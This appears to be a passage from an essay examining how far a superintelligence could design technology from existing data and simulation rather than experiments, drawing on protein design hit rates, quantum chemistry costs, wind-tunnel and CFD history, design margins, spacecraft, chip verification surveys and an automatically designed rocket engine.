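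### What AlphaFold found in old data

DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best real example of an AI learning more from existing data than people had managed to. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is far easier than measuring the shape, which can take months or years in the laboratory.

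The Protein Data Bank has collected measured protein structures since 1971. By 2021 it held just over 180,000 of them, covering more than 55,000 different proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Biologists knew almost 220 million protein sequences by then.

The first AlphaFold was trained on 29,427 of the measured structures. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* describes AlphaFold's results in CASP13, a 2018 contest to predict protein shapes that the organisers had not yet published. Of 43 protein sections with no similar known structure, it predicted 24 with high accuracy, more than any other entrant. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, won the next contest by a wide margin. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that DeepMind's public database now offers more than 200 million predicted structures. That is about 3,600 for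 each protein laboratories had measured by 2021.

Both versions compared each protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other useful, so over millions of years they tend to change together. Biologists had collected most of these sequences for other purposes. Like the old heat records in the alloy example, each sequence provided little information by itself and became valuable only when combined with many others.

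Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of laboratory work had determined structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58%.

Yudkowsky recalls that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. He argued only that it could predict the folding of proteins specially chosen to fold in simple ways. Ordinary AI later learned to predict the folding of natural proteins in general, so the sceptics were badly wrong and even Yudkowsky's claim had been cautious. He considers this a warning to anyone who is sure that a superintelligence would need long experiments.

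But AlphaFold also relied on half a century of measurements. It shows that a large archive can contain answers to far more questions than its collectors asked, but it is much weaker evidence about what can be inferred in fields without one.

Later models, called protein language models, learn from sequences alone. They learn to predict amino acids in much the same way as chatbots learn to predict words. *AI for Biologists*, a review from November 2026, reports that these models group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being given either property. They can also predict which mutations will damage a protein, without having been trained on laboratory results about mutations.

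They can do this because evolution has already run an enormous number of tests. A mutation that ruins an essential protein tends to disappear, so the sequences that survive are a record of what works. The research organisation Biohub (2026) trained its model on about 2.8 billion of these sequences. An AI designing a machine unlike anything in nature would have no comparable record to learn from.

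### How often new protein designs work

Designing a new protein is a harder test than predicting the shape of a natural one. Researchers often design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, because attachment can block a disease process and laboratories can measure it quickly. A binder design that attaches to its target is called a hit.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. Shanehsazzadeh, a researcher at Anthropic, gave its Claude models a long written protocol and a set of open-source design tools. The models chose where on each target the proteins should bind and which designs to submit, without human help on any design decision. Each campaign took one or two days. Of the 1,320 designs with usable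 results, 354 bound.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described a different approach, in which a general-purpose model designed the shapes of new binders using only reasoning and code. Specialised models still supplied sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

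| Designs tested | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, new binders for five targets (Infobae) | 35 of 322 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2, new binding loops for known antibodies (Infobae) | 128 of 182 | 70% |
| Claude, new binders for 15 targets (Shanehsazzadeh) | 354 of 1,320 | 27% |
| Claude, only the design it ranked first in each list (Shanehsazzadeh) | 20 of 41 | 49% |
| ESMFold2, small binders for five targets (Biohub) | not stated | 36–88% |
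| ESMFold2, antibody-like binders (Biohub) | not stated | 15–29% |

These figures don't show how the systems rank, because the targets differ and a team can raise its hit rate by discarding more of its doubtful designs before testing. But GPT-6.2's two results suggest that a design is much more likely to work if it stays close to something known. GPT-6.2 succeeded far more often when it changed part of an antibody that already bound its target than when it started from a new shape.

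Some scientists wonder whether language models have learned general rules about proteins or are partly reproducing their training data (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*). Simple copying can't explain all the successes. For one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Shanehsazzadeh compared Claude's designs with every protein in the Protein Data Bank and found no close match for 98% of the designs.

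### How many designs are enough

A designer who needs only one success can make up for a hit rate of 11% by testing several designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, 26 designs give about a 95% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.89²⁶, or about 5%. At Claude's overall rate of 27%, ten designs would be enough.

Real designs are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others. GPT-6.2's 35 successes included 18 on one target and one on another. If OpenAI divided the 322 designs about equally among the five targets, the hit rate was about 28% on the easiest and 1.6% on the hardest. A 95% chance of success would then require about 10 designs for the easiest target and 190 for the hardest. For a target picked at random from the five, 26 designs would give about a 78% chance of success, instead of the 95%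 expected if designs were independent.

The problem is even clearer in Claude's results, where 72 of 90 designs bound one target but none of 90 bound another, a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose. If every design had an independent 27% chance of binding, 90 failures in a row would happen less than once in a trillion attempts, so something about that target made all the designs fail.

Similar designs also tend to succeed or fail together, so testing 26 versions of one idea provides much less information than testing 26 different ideas. Twelve of Claude's designs bound TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, but eight of the twelve were versions of one underlying shape.

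Predicting more accurately which targets will be difficult would help, but current scoring tools give little warning. The designs for Claude's three least successful targets had typical confidence scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two much more successful targets. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that laboratory screening is still the only way to learn which targets a campaign has succeeded on. A superintelligence might find a better warning sign in the existing data, if there is one.

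Binding is also only the first thing a useful protein has to do. Nobody tested whether Claude's binders changed how their targets behave. Biohub did test this for one of its own targets, PD-L1, which some cancers use to evade the immune system, and found that its binders restored signalling in immune cells in the laboratory. A medicine would also have to work safely in the human body, and sequence databases contain much less information about that.

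Higher hit rates have reduced the number of tests far more than the time spent waiting for results. Early projects could already screen tens of thousands of designs in one pool, so they did not need thousands of rounds to find a binder. When all the designs fail for the same reason, the designer still has to find out why and wait for another round.

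## What simulation can replace and where it fails

When the scientific record doesn't contain an answer, a superintelligence could try to calculate it by simulation, which means computing how a system will behave instead of building and measuring it. Physicists already know the laws needed to simulate most technology. Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were known, but that they led to equations too complicated to solve. Computers can now solve many of those equations, at least approximately, but the computation required rises so steeply with the size of the system that it still limits what engineers can simulate.

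### Why exact chemistry is so expensive

The strength of a material and the speed of a reaction both depend on the energy of electrons. Schrödinger's equation gives that energy, but electrons repel one another, so a calculation has to consider combined arrangements of all of them. If each electron had only two possible states, 10 electrons would have about 1,000 arrangements and 100 electrons would have about 10³⁰. The computation needed to solve the equation therefore grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*.

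Chemists therefore approximate. Their standard accurate method, CCSD(T), first assumes that each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then adds corrections for how electrons avoid each other in pairs and, more roughly, in threes. The computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

Density functional theory (DFT) needs much less computation because it replaces the combined arrangements of the electrons with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The computing time for its simpler versions grows as the third power of the system's size. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the quantum effects that electrons have on each other. Nobody does, so chemists choose among hundreds of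 approximate formulas, often by checking which one has agreed with experiments on similar molecules. Formulas called hybrid functionals are usually more accurate, but their computing time grows as the fourth power or faster.

| Method | Growth of cost with size | Cost of doubling the size | What a million times more computing power allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | exponential | the square of the original cost | about 20 more electrons, if each one doubles the cost |
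| CCSD(T) | seventh power | 128 times | a molecule 7 times as large |
| Hybrid DFT | fourth power | 16 times | a molecule 32 times as large |
| Simpler DFT | third power | 8 times | a molecule 100 times as large |

Computing power alone would thus do little for the most accurate methods. Better methods, which can be invented by thinking, could help much more. Chemists already have versions of CCSD(T) that need far less computation for large molecules because they ignore the weak correlations between distant electrons. Theorists have shown that an efficient exact method for every system of electrons is very unlikely to exist, even on a quantum computer. But the molecules that engineers care about may be much easier to simulate than the worst case, and nobody knows by how much.

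### How small errors become large ones

Chemists usually want calculated energies to be accurate to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). That is around 1% of the energy needed to break a typical bond between two carbon atoms, which is about 85 kcal/mol.

Simulation isn't always accurate enough to predict reaction rates, because they depend exponentially on energy. Molecules have to get over an energy barrier to react, and the rate is roughly proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the height of the barrier, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of e^(1/0.6), or about five. An error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 150-fold, so a reaction that takes an hour could be predicted to take six days if the barrier is overestimated, or 24 seconds if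 it is underestimated.

*Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* (2026) compares several methods on a single reaction whose barrier is, by the best estimate, 9.59 kcal/mol. MP2, an older method that needs less computation, puts the barrier at 13.23, which makes the reaction about 50 times too slow at 300 kelvin. CCSD(T) gives 10.01, and even that small error cuts the rate to 45% of the best estimate. Part of the error comes from the limited set of mathematical functions used to describe where the electrons are. Solving the Schrödinger equation exactly with the same set still gives only half the best-estimate rate, while CCSD(T) with a larger set gives 70%. Schemes that combine or extrapolate from several calculations give rates within 10% of the best estimate.

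Such errors matter less at high temperatures, or when an engineer only needs a reaction to finish overnight. At 1,000 kelvin, the CCSD(T) calculation that gave 45% of the best rate gives 74%. The errors matter a great deal when a desired reaction must be faster than a side reaction. If the desired reaction is actually five times as fast, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the difference between the two barriers can make them look equally fast. Luise and colleagues say that computer searches for new molecules and materials often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

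### What machine learning has changed

For decades, a more accurate functional nearly always required more computation. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a small neural network called Skala to serve as the functional, the missing formula in DFT. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, the current version has a weighted average error of 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best hybrid functional they tested. The computation Skala needs grows with system size only as fast as that of simpler DFT.

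The team trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from accurate calculations on small molecules. This supports the case that a superintelligence could design technology quickly, because it could produce as much of this data as its computers allowed, without a laboratory. Chemists needed experiments mainly to establish that these calculations were reliable.

But the method works best where those calculations work best. In a test on the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, Skala's average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 ordinary cases and 1.23 for all 200, which implies an average of about 4.6 for the other 17. In those 17 molecules, several arrangements of the electrons are about equally important, which makes the method that produced most of the training data unreliable. Similar difficulties are common in metal catalysts and partly broken bonds. Skala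 also had an average error of 12.7 kcal/mol on a set of problems that exposes a well-known weakness of DFT.

Another approach corrects the results of an ordinary DFT calculation. *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size* (2026) describes a model that does this in 0.10 to 0.14 seconds per molecule. The model's energies differ from accurate coupled-cluster results by roughly 0.6 kcal/mol, and it uses about a hundredth of the compute that CCSD(T) needs.

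Machine-learned force fields are faster still because they predict the forces on atoms directly from the atoms' positions, without calculating the electrons. With careful programming, the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), so a million times more computing power could simulate a million times more atoms.

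Force fields are already useful for finding the arrangement of atoms at the top of a reaction's energy barrier, which used to take a lot of computing time. In *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the most successful force field, trained on a large collection of DFT calculations called OMol25, helped find this arrangement for 28 of 29 test reactions. Finding the arrangement is easier than calculating the barrier's height accurately enough to predict the reaction rate.

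Accuracy varies a lot with the material. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) reports that a new force field reduced the average energy error for crystals from 33.7 to 29.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The lower error is about 0.7 kcal/mol per atom, which could add up to almost 70 kcal/mol in a 100-atom piece of crystal, although much of the error cancels when a chemist compares two similar structures.

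A force field also reproduces the errors of the method that produced its training data. In the comparison of methods on a single reaction, each force field matched the barrier given by the method it was trained on to within 0.03 kcal/mol, right or wrong. Force fields can also fail on atoms in unfamiliar surroundings. *A System-Independent Metadynamics Strategy for Reactive Training Data* (2026) found that a model trained on OMol25 was much less accurate on reacting molecules unlike those in its training data. Mislabelled examples in OMol25 may explain some of the drop.

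These gains make it likely that a superintelligence could screen far more candidates by computer than chemists can today, and send far fewer bad ones to the laboratory. They give less reason for confidence about technology unlike anything in the existing data. There the AI would have to check its fast calculations against much slower ones, and for some materials even the slower ones may be inaccurate.

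### Simple rules for complicated systems

Engineers check designs for chips with billions of transistors without simulating the electrons in the whole chip. They simulate and measure individual transistors, then summarise the results in equations that give the current for any voltages. Circuit designers use these equations to simulate larger groups of transistors. For the whole chip, designers treat small groups of transistors as logic gates, which take in 0s and 1s and output 0s and 1s.

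This layered modelling works so well for digital chips partly because every gate corrects small errors in its input voltage. If a signal that should be 1 volt arrives at 0.9 volts, the gate still treats it as a 1 and passes on nearly the full voltage. Small errors therefore don't build up, and the simple rules remain true however many gates the designer connects.

Chemists also work in layers. They use accurate calculations on small molecules to train a DFT functional, use DFT to produce data on larger molecules, and use those data to train a force field for simulating still larger systems. The later steps don't correct errors from the earlier ones. Luise and colleagues point out that force fields trained on DFT data have the same limitations as DFT.

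Layered modelling would let a superintelligence design things much too large to simulate directly, so the exponential growth in computation needed for exact chemistry does not by itself rule out complicated machines. The AI would need simple rules for how parts behave that stay accurate when the parts are put together. Engineers derive such rules for transistors partly from measurements of devices made in the factory that will produce the chip. No such measurements exist at first for a new kind of part, including the tools proposed for molecular manufacturing.

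### Pinball and unmeasured detail

Unlike logic gates, some systems magnify every small error. Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives a simple example. Unlike the worn pinball table in the argument over hands-on experience, Heninger's imaginary table is flat and frictionless. Three round discs stand in a triangle on it, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are at least 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs.

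Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d when it reaches a disc of radius R. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a point where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. After it travels the distance L to the next disc, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

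An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game any further. Measuring the ball's position more precisely would not help, because under quantum mechanics that would make its speed less certain.

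Better measurement helps little. A measurement error of a tenth of a millimetre grows larger than the disc's radius by the fourth bounce, and an error of a thousandth of a millimetre does so by the seventh. Improving the measurement another 10,000 times, to the size of an atom, adds only five bounces.

Heninger's mathematics is sound, but its implications for skill are much less clear. He wrote that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several people objected that controlling something is different from predicting it. One noted that professional players can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had already explained why this is possible. Good players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps where its path is predictable.

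An engineer has even more freedom than a player and can usually choose a design whose behaviour is easy to predict. Engineers can also correct errors while they are still small. A commenter gave the example of fusion experiments, where fast control systems keep adjusting the magnetic fields that hold the hot plasma, which would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The commenter also observed that speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another, so a fast enough controller needs only a rough forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that rapid vibration can hold a chaotic pendulum upright, and that Heninger's kind of argument, if it worked, would also show that humans can't plan.

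These replies seem right about most engineering, where people build the system themselves. They apply less well to a living body or the weather, which nobody designed to be predictable. Fast control also depends on sensors and a fairly good model of how the system responds.

### Wings and wind tunnels

Turbulent air is chaotic too, yet airlines trust aircraft to fly in it. An aircraft designer needs to know the average lift and drag on a wing, not the path of every eddy. AI Impacts notes that when chaos rules out an exact prediction, it is often still possible to predict the statistics of the motion.

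Engineers simulate airflow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The usual programs estimate the average effect of the smallest eddies with formulas based partly on experiments, instead of simulating those eddies directly. These formulas work well while air flows smoothly along the wing, but they are much less reliable when the air separates from the surface and forms large swirls, as it does in hard turns or near a stall. Finer simulations rely less on the formulas, but doubling the resolution takes about 16 times as much computing, because it requires twice as many points in each of three dimensions and twice as many time steps.

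Boeing has used CFD to replace much of its wind-tunnel testing of wings. A chart in Ball's *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008) shows that the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, around 1980, and 11 for the 787, in 2005. The figures for the aircraft developed in between were 38, 18 and 11, so the number had apparently stopped falling before the 787. From the 767 to the 787, the number of CFD runs increased 60-fold.

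The earlier figure is uncertain. Boeing (2003) said in a press release that it had tested more than 50 wing configurations for the 767, but in another release it gave 60 as the most it had ever tested. The company may have counted small variations differently. Either way, the number fell by a factor of about five to seven.

Total testing has fallen much less, if at all. Edward Kraft's *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (2010), written at a US Air Force test centre, found that developing an aircraft or other flight system took as many wind-tunnel hours as it had 20 years earlier. Kraft says a campaign for a major aircraft takes about 22,000 hours. Boeing expected to need more than 15,000 hours for the 787, even though it was testing fewer than a dozen wings.

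The two findings are consistent because engineers use wind tunnels for more than choosing a wing. CFD lets them reject most candidate shapes, but they still have to measure the chosen shape with its flaps out, at many speeds and angles, and under conditions it will rarely meet in service. Kraft estimates that engineers collect about 2.5 million data points to establish how an aircraft responds to its controls. Computing them one by one would have taken between 100 and 1,200 years with the tools of 2010. Tinoco (2009), in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, presents the same Boeing chart and credits CFD with halving the tunnel testing needed to develop an aircraft's outer shape, a much smaller reduction than in the number of wings.

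Kraft's figures are also weighted towards military aircraft, which manoeuvre more violently than airliners. Many of them fly under constant computer control, and the control software relies on an accurate model of how the aircraft responds. Engineers therefore collect more wind tunnel data for each design than they did before such software, contrary to the suggestion in the replies to Heninger that computer control reduces the need for accurate predictions.

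Some of the hours are also due to habit. Wind tunnels became about four times as productive in the 1990s, but the F-35 used roughly as many hours as the F-22 had a decade earlier, because engineers took more data. Several companies told Kraft that they never use a large fraction of the data they collect and keep it as a "security blanket" in case something goes wrong. He proposes simulating first and testing only where the simulations are most uncertain, which a superintelligence could presumably do very well. At the 6,000 hours a year that Kraft gives as American capacity, 22,000 hours of testing take more than three and a half years, but many of the measurements don't depend on each other's results, so a superintelligence could also spread them across more tunnels.

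### Knowing when to trust the simulation

To skip a test safely, an engineer needs to know that the simulation is right about the specific design. In 2006, specialists used well-established CFD programs to predict how a small fairing, a smooth cover where the wing meets the body, would change an aircraft's drag. Tinoco shows that their predictions varied widely. After he removed the results with large regions of separated air and odd pressure patterns, the rest agreed much better, and a NASA wind tunnel test confirmed them in October 2007. The simulations had produced the correct answer more than a year before the test, but to find it, an engineer would have had to know which results to discard.

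The measurements can also mislead. Tinoco describes a CFD team that struggled for nearly a year to match a test result. The shock wave's position on the wing was extremely sensitive to the exact speed and angle of the air, so repeated tests didn't match each other closely either. In another case, the simulation and test probably disagreed because the simulated wing had slightly the wrong twist. A better program wouldn't have solved either problem, but a more careful reasoner might have spotted both much sooner.

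For *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (2012), Malik and Bushnell asked experts from industry, universities and government how far CFD could go. The experts agreed that for steady cruising flight, engineers used wind tunnels only for final checks. They expected tunnels to remain important for conditions where much of the airflow separates from the aircraft's surface. They thought CFD could largely take over there too after computers had improved for another 20 years, but only if researchers developed an accurate way to model complex turbulence. They wanted more wind-tunnel tests to help develop and validate such a model.

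Most of those 20 years have now passed, and wind tunnels remain in heavy use. NASA's Langley centre closed 22 of them between 1980 and the time of the study, partly because of rising costs and a shortage of new aircraft programmes. *Transonic industrial wind tunnel testing in the 2020s* (2021) found that the number of industrial tunnels for speeds near that of sound was growing worldwide and that existing ones were busy. A large tunnel at Marknesse in the Netherlands, built to last 20 years, is still in full operation after 50, according to Aerospace Testing International. The manufacturer Textron chose to test its Nexus electric aircraft in a tunnel because the airflow around the aircraft's rotors is much harder to compute, its former head of electric aviation told the same publication.

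Even simulation and wind tunnels together miss some faults. Kraft reports that flight tests of military aircraft reveal ten structural flaws on average, and that fixing one can cost up to $1 billion and take a year or more. Serious late faults usually appear where major systems meet, for example where the airflow loads the structure unexpectedly. Layered modelling is also weakest there, because each team's rules describe only its own part.

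Some of these flaws come from poor coordination. Structural engineers traditionally worked from air pressures measured on an early model while their colleagues kept changing the aircraft's shape, and the measurements were too expensive to repeat each time. An AI that kept every calculation up to date could avoid such mistakes without new physics. Other flaws come from swirling air that strikes the tail at steep angles, which engineers could not simulate reliably when Kraft wrote. A superintelligence would need a better turbulence model to predict these flaws, and it would probably have to test that model before anyone could safely rely on it.

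## Designing to work the first time

An engineer who can't predict how turbulent air will strike an aircraft's tail can sometimes move the tail out of its path. Similarly, a superintelligence could avoid a great deal of testing by choosing designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, because this doesn't require learning anything new about nature. Drexler's proposals for molecular manufacturing rely on this approach, which he has explained more fully than anyone else.

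### Why engineers can live with ignorance

Drexler argues in *Radical Abundance* (quoted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*) that scientists and engineers need different kinds of knowledge. Scientists look for the one correct theory. If they have three theories about an elephant's ancestry, at least two are wrong, and a fourth only adds to the uncertainty. If car engineers have three workable designs for a suspension, they can build any of them, and a fourth gives them another option.

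Engineers can therefore leave some questions unanswered. Suppose their predictions might be wrong by 10% for reasons nobody understands. A scientist would want to find out why, but Drexler's engineer adds a 50% safety margin instead. If a beam has to carry 10 tonnes, the engineer designs it to carry 15. If it turns out 10% weaker than calculated, it will still carry 13.5 tonnes. A design margin like this is performance given up so that a design works even if the predictions are somewhat wrong.

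According to extracts on Farnam Street, Drexler also recommends building from parts that engineers already understand, and dividing machines into modules that affect each other only in limited ways. Engineers can then test each module separately. Digital chip designers already do all of this with logic gates.

He thinks people overestimate how unpredictable machines are because they generalize from weather, crystals and natural proteins, which are hard to predict but were not designed to be predictable. Heninger's critics made much the same argument about pinball. The argument is weaker for living bodies, and for machines whose parts nobody has measured yet.

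### Exploratory engineering

Drexler applies the same reasoning to machines that nobody can build yet. In what he calls exploratory engineering, he uses known science and cautious assumptions to work out what such machines could do. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010) explains that this kind of design leads to an understanding of what future factories could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does.

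The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* restricts this kind of work to mature, well-verified laws of physics. That excludes wormholes, whose underlying theory is too new, and much better long-range weather forecasts, which would require scientific discoveries. If a cautious design would work within these restrictions, future engineers should be able to do at least as well.

Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the classic success. He showed that a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Escaping Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach 4.6 kilometres per second, the rocket has to weigh about 11 times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it would have to weigh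 more than 70,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could tell in 1903 that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not, although nobody could build the rocket yet. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler says that the physics was well understood but the skill to build large aerospace vehicles was missing.

Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to almost the whole world. Denain and Ho estimate that he was about 19 years ahead of the technology. Clarke was right about the orbit but imagined the relays as space stations with crews. This error didn't affect his argument, because he only had to show that some version of the system would work.

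We can learn little from these two successes about how often the method works. Denain and Ho admit that they chose their examples to make a point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets work, and have mostly forgotten the equally careful proposals that failed.

Exploratory engineering is also a poor guide to timing. The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Drexler's technical work, points out in *My Critique Of Drexler* that this kind of analysis would be consistent with nanotechnology arriving after a few centuries of steady progress, or after millennia of slower progress. Neither Tsiolkovsky nor Clarke produced a detailed design that somebody could build and expect to work the first time. A superintelligence would also have to produce such a design and decide how much margin to leave.

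### What margins cost near a physical limit

A large safety margin keeps a design from getting close to a physical limit. Suppose an engineer predicts the greatest load a part can bear, with a standard error (the typical size of the prediction's error) of 10%. To be safe, the engineer keeps the load three standard errors below the predicted limit, so the part can carry only 70% of that limit. If the standard error were 1%, the part could carry 97%.

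Engineers can reduce the error by averaging independent measurements, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of measurements, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many.

| Standard error | Measurements, compared with the first row | Usable share of the limit, three standard errors below | Usable share of the limit, five standard errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
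| 10% | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 97% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The last column matters for complicated machines. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a part designed three standard errors below its predicted limit fails about once in 740 cases. That is fine for a single part, but if a machine has 1,000 such parts with independent errors, the chance that they all hold is only about 26%. At five standard errors, the chance is above 99.9%.

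Better theory can reduce the number of measurements needed when someone can calculate how the errors arise. Suppose a hundred test pieces break at different loads because their thickness varies slightly. With a theory of how strength depends on thickness, an engineer could measure each piece's thickness and correct for it, and the remaining scatter might be small enough that a few tests would do. A theory can also remove an error that all the measurements share, which averaging can't do. But it can't make the factory more consistent, so if the thickness of the finished parts varies unpredictably, the design still needs a margin for that.

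The extra measurements may also cost more money than time, since a superintelligence with enough equipment could make all 10,000 at once.

Leaving a wide margin is much less of a drawback where today's technology is far from the limit. A rocket engine that reached only 70% of its possible exhaust speed would be worse than the engines we already have, but a computer that fell 30% short of a thousandfold improvement would still be 700 times better than today's. A superintelligence that wanted its first designs to work would therefore probably start with very cautious ones and approach the limits only after measuring how they behaved.

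### Spacecraft

Engineers can rarely repair a space probe after launch, and they have a mixed record of making probes work the first time. In 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Engineers had tested the parts but could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker. The landing worked, and NASA landed another rover the same way in 2021.

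NASA lost two Mars probes in 1999. The first flew too close to the planet because one team's software produced thruster data in imperial units and another team's software treated them as metric. The second probably shut off its engines too early because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing. Neither fault involved unknown physics, so a sufficiently careful reasoner could have found both before launch.

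The design of GPS allowed for a scientific doubt. A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites, and Ashby (2003), in *Relativity in the Global Positioning System*, explains that the system would fail if its designers ignored relativity. Einstein's theories imply that a clock in a GPS orbit runs faster than one on the ground by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The difference adds up to 38 microseconds a day, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds.

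According to a well-known and largely true story, some of the people involved did not believe this, so engineers gave the first satellite a switch that could turn the correction on. The satellite, NTS-2, carried the first caesium atomic clock into orbit in June 1977. In *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, Ashby writes that people knew a correction was needed but were unsure of its size and even its direction, and that some doubted whether relativity mattered at all. The engineers built in a frequency synthesiser that they could switch on after launch if the clock ran at the predicted rate.

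*Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS-2 Satellite* (Buisson, Easton and McCaskill, 1978), the Navy's own account, confirms the measurement and the correction but doesn't mention the doubters. Engineers started the caesium clock on 9 July, found that its rate was within 1% of the prediction, and applied the correction on 3 August.

NTS-2 is a real example of the kind of device Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, one that works whichever of several guesses is true. The engineers postponed the experiment until the satellite was in orbit, where it took 25 days and didn't require a second launch. They could also correct smaller errors by remote control. In October they made a fine adjustment that changed the clock's rate almost twice as much as they expected, but this did no harm because the change was only about 1.5 parts in a trillion. This approach works when designers know in advance which quantity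 might be wrong and can provide a way to adjust it.

### Computer chips

New chips rarely work the first time, even though engineers understand transistors and logic gates very well. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey conducted with the Wilson Research Group, 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most respondents reported needing several versions.

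Earlier surveys found first-silicon success rates of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The long decline is less certain than it looks, because Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024. The latest survey covered 320 people working on such chips, an especially large share of whom design processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens sells software for finding design errors, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

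Even so, the fall since 2024 is large, and Siemens used the same recruitment method in both years. Engineers already spend about half of project time checking their designs. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that the remaining faults increasingly arise where separately checked parts meet. A chip can pass its simulated tests with every block correct and still fail when the hardware, software and power supply interact in real use.

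The survey's results count against the idea that understanding the parts is enough, but they are much more encouraging about what superintelligence could do. Errors in logic and function remain a major cause of new versions, and they are present in the design files before anyone makes the chip. Finding them takes thought and computing rather than new facts about nature. The low success rate is also partly due to companies' choices. They keep adding features and complexity, and many apparently would rather risk another round of manufacturing than delay the first. A company that cared only about first-time success could sell a simpler chip.

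### Rocket engines

LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, designs rocket engines automatically with a program called Noyron. Noyron's makers wrote established engineering rules and physics into it by hand, drawing on 120 academic journals, according to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024). Two weeks before manufacturing an engine, they switched to a different fuel and oxidiser, and the program redesigned the engine to suit.

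The resulting engine, 3D-printed in copper, produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about 500 kilograms. LEAP 71 (2024) reported that the design took less than two weeks and that the engine worked on the first attempt, firing for 3.5 seconds and then for 12. Airborne Engineering, which operates the test site, confirmed the longer firing in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024).

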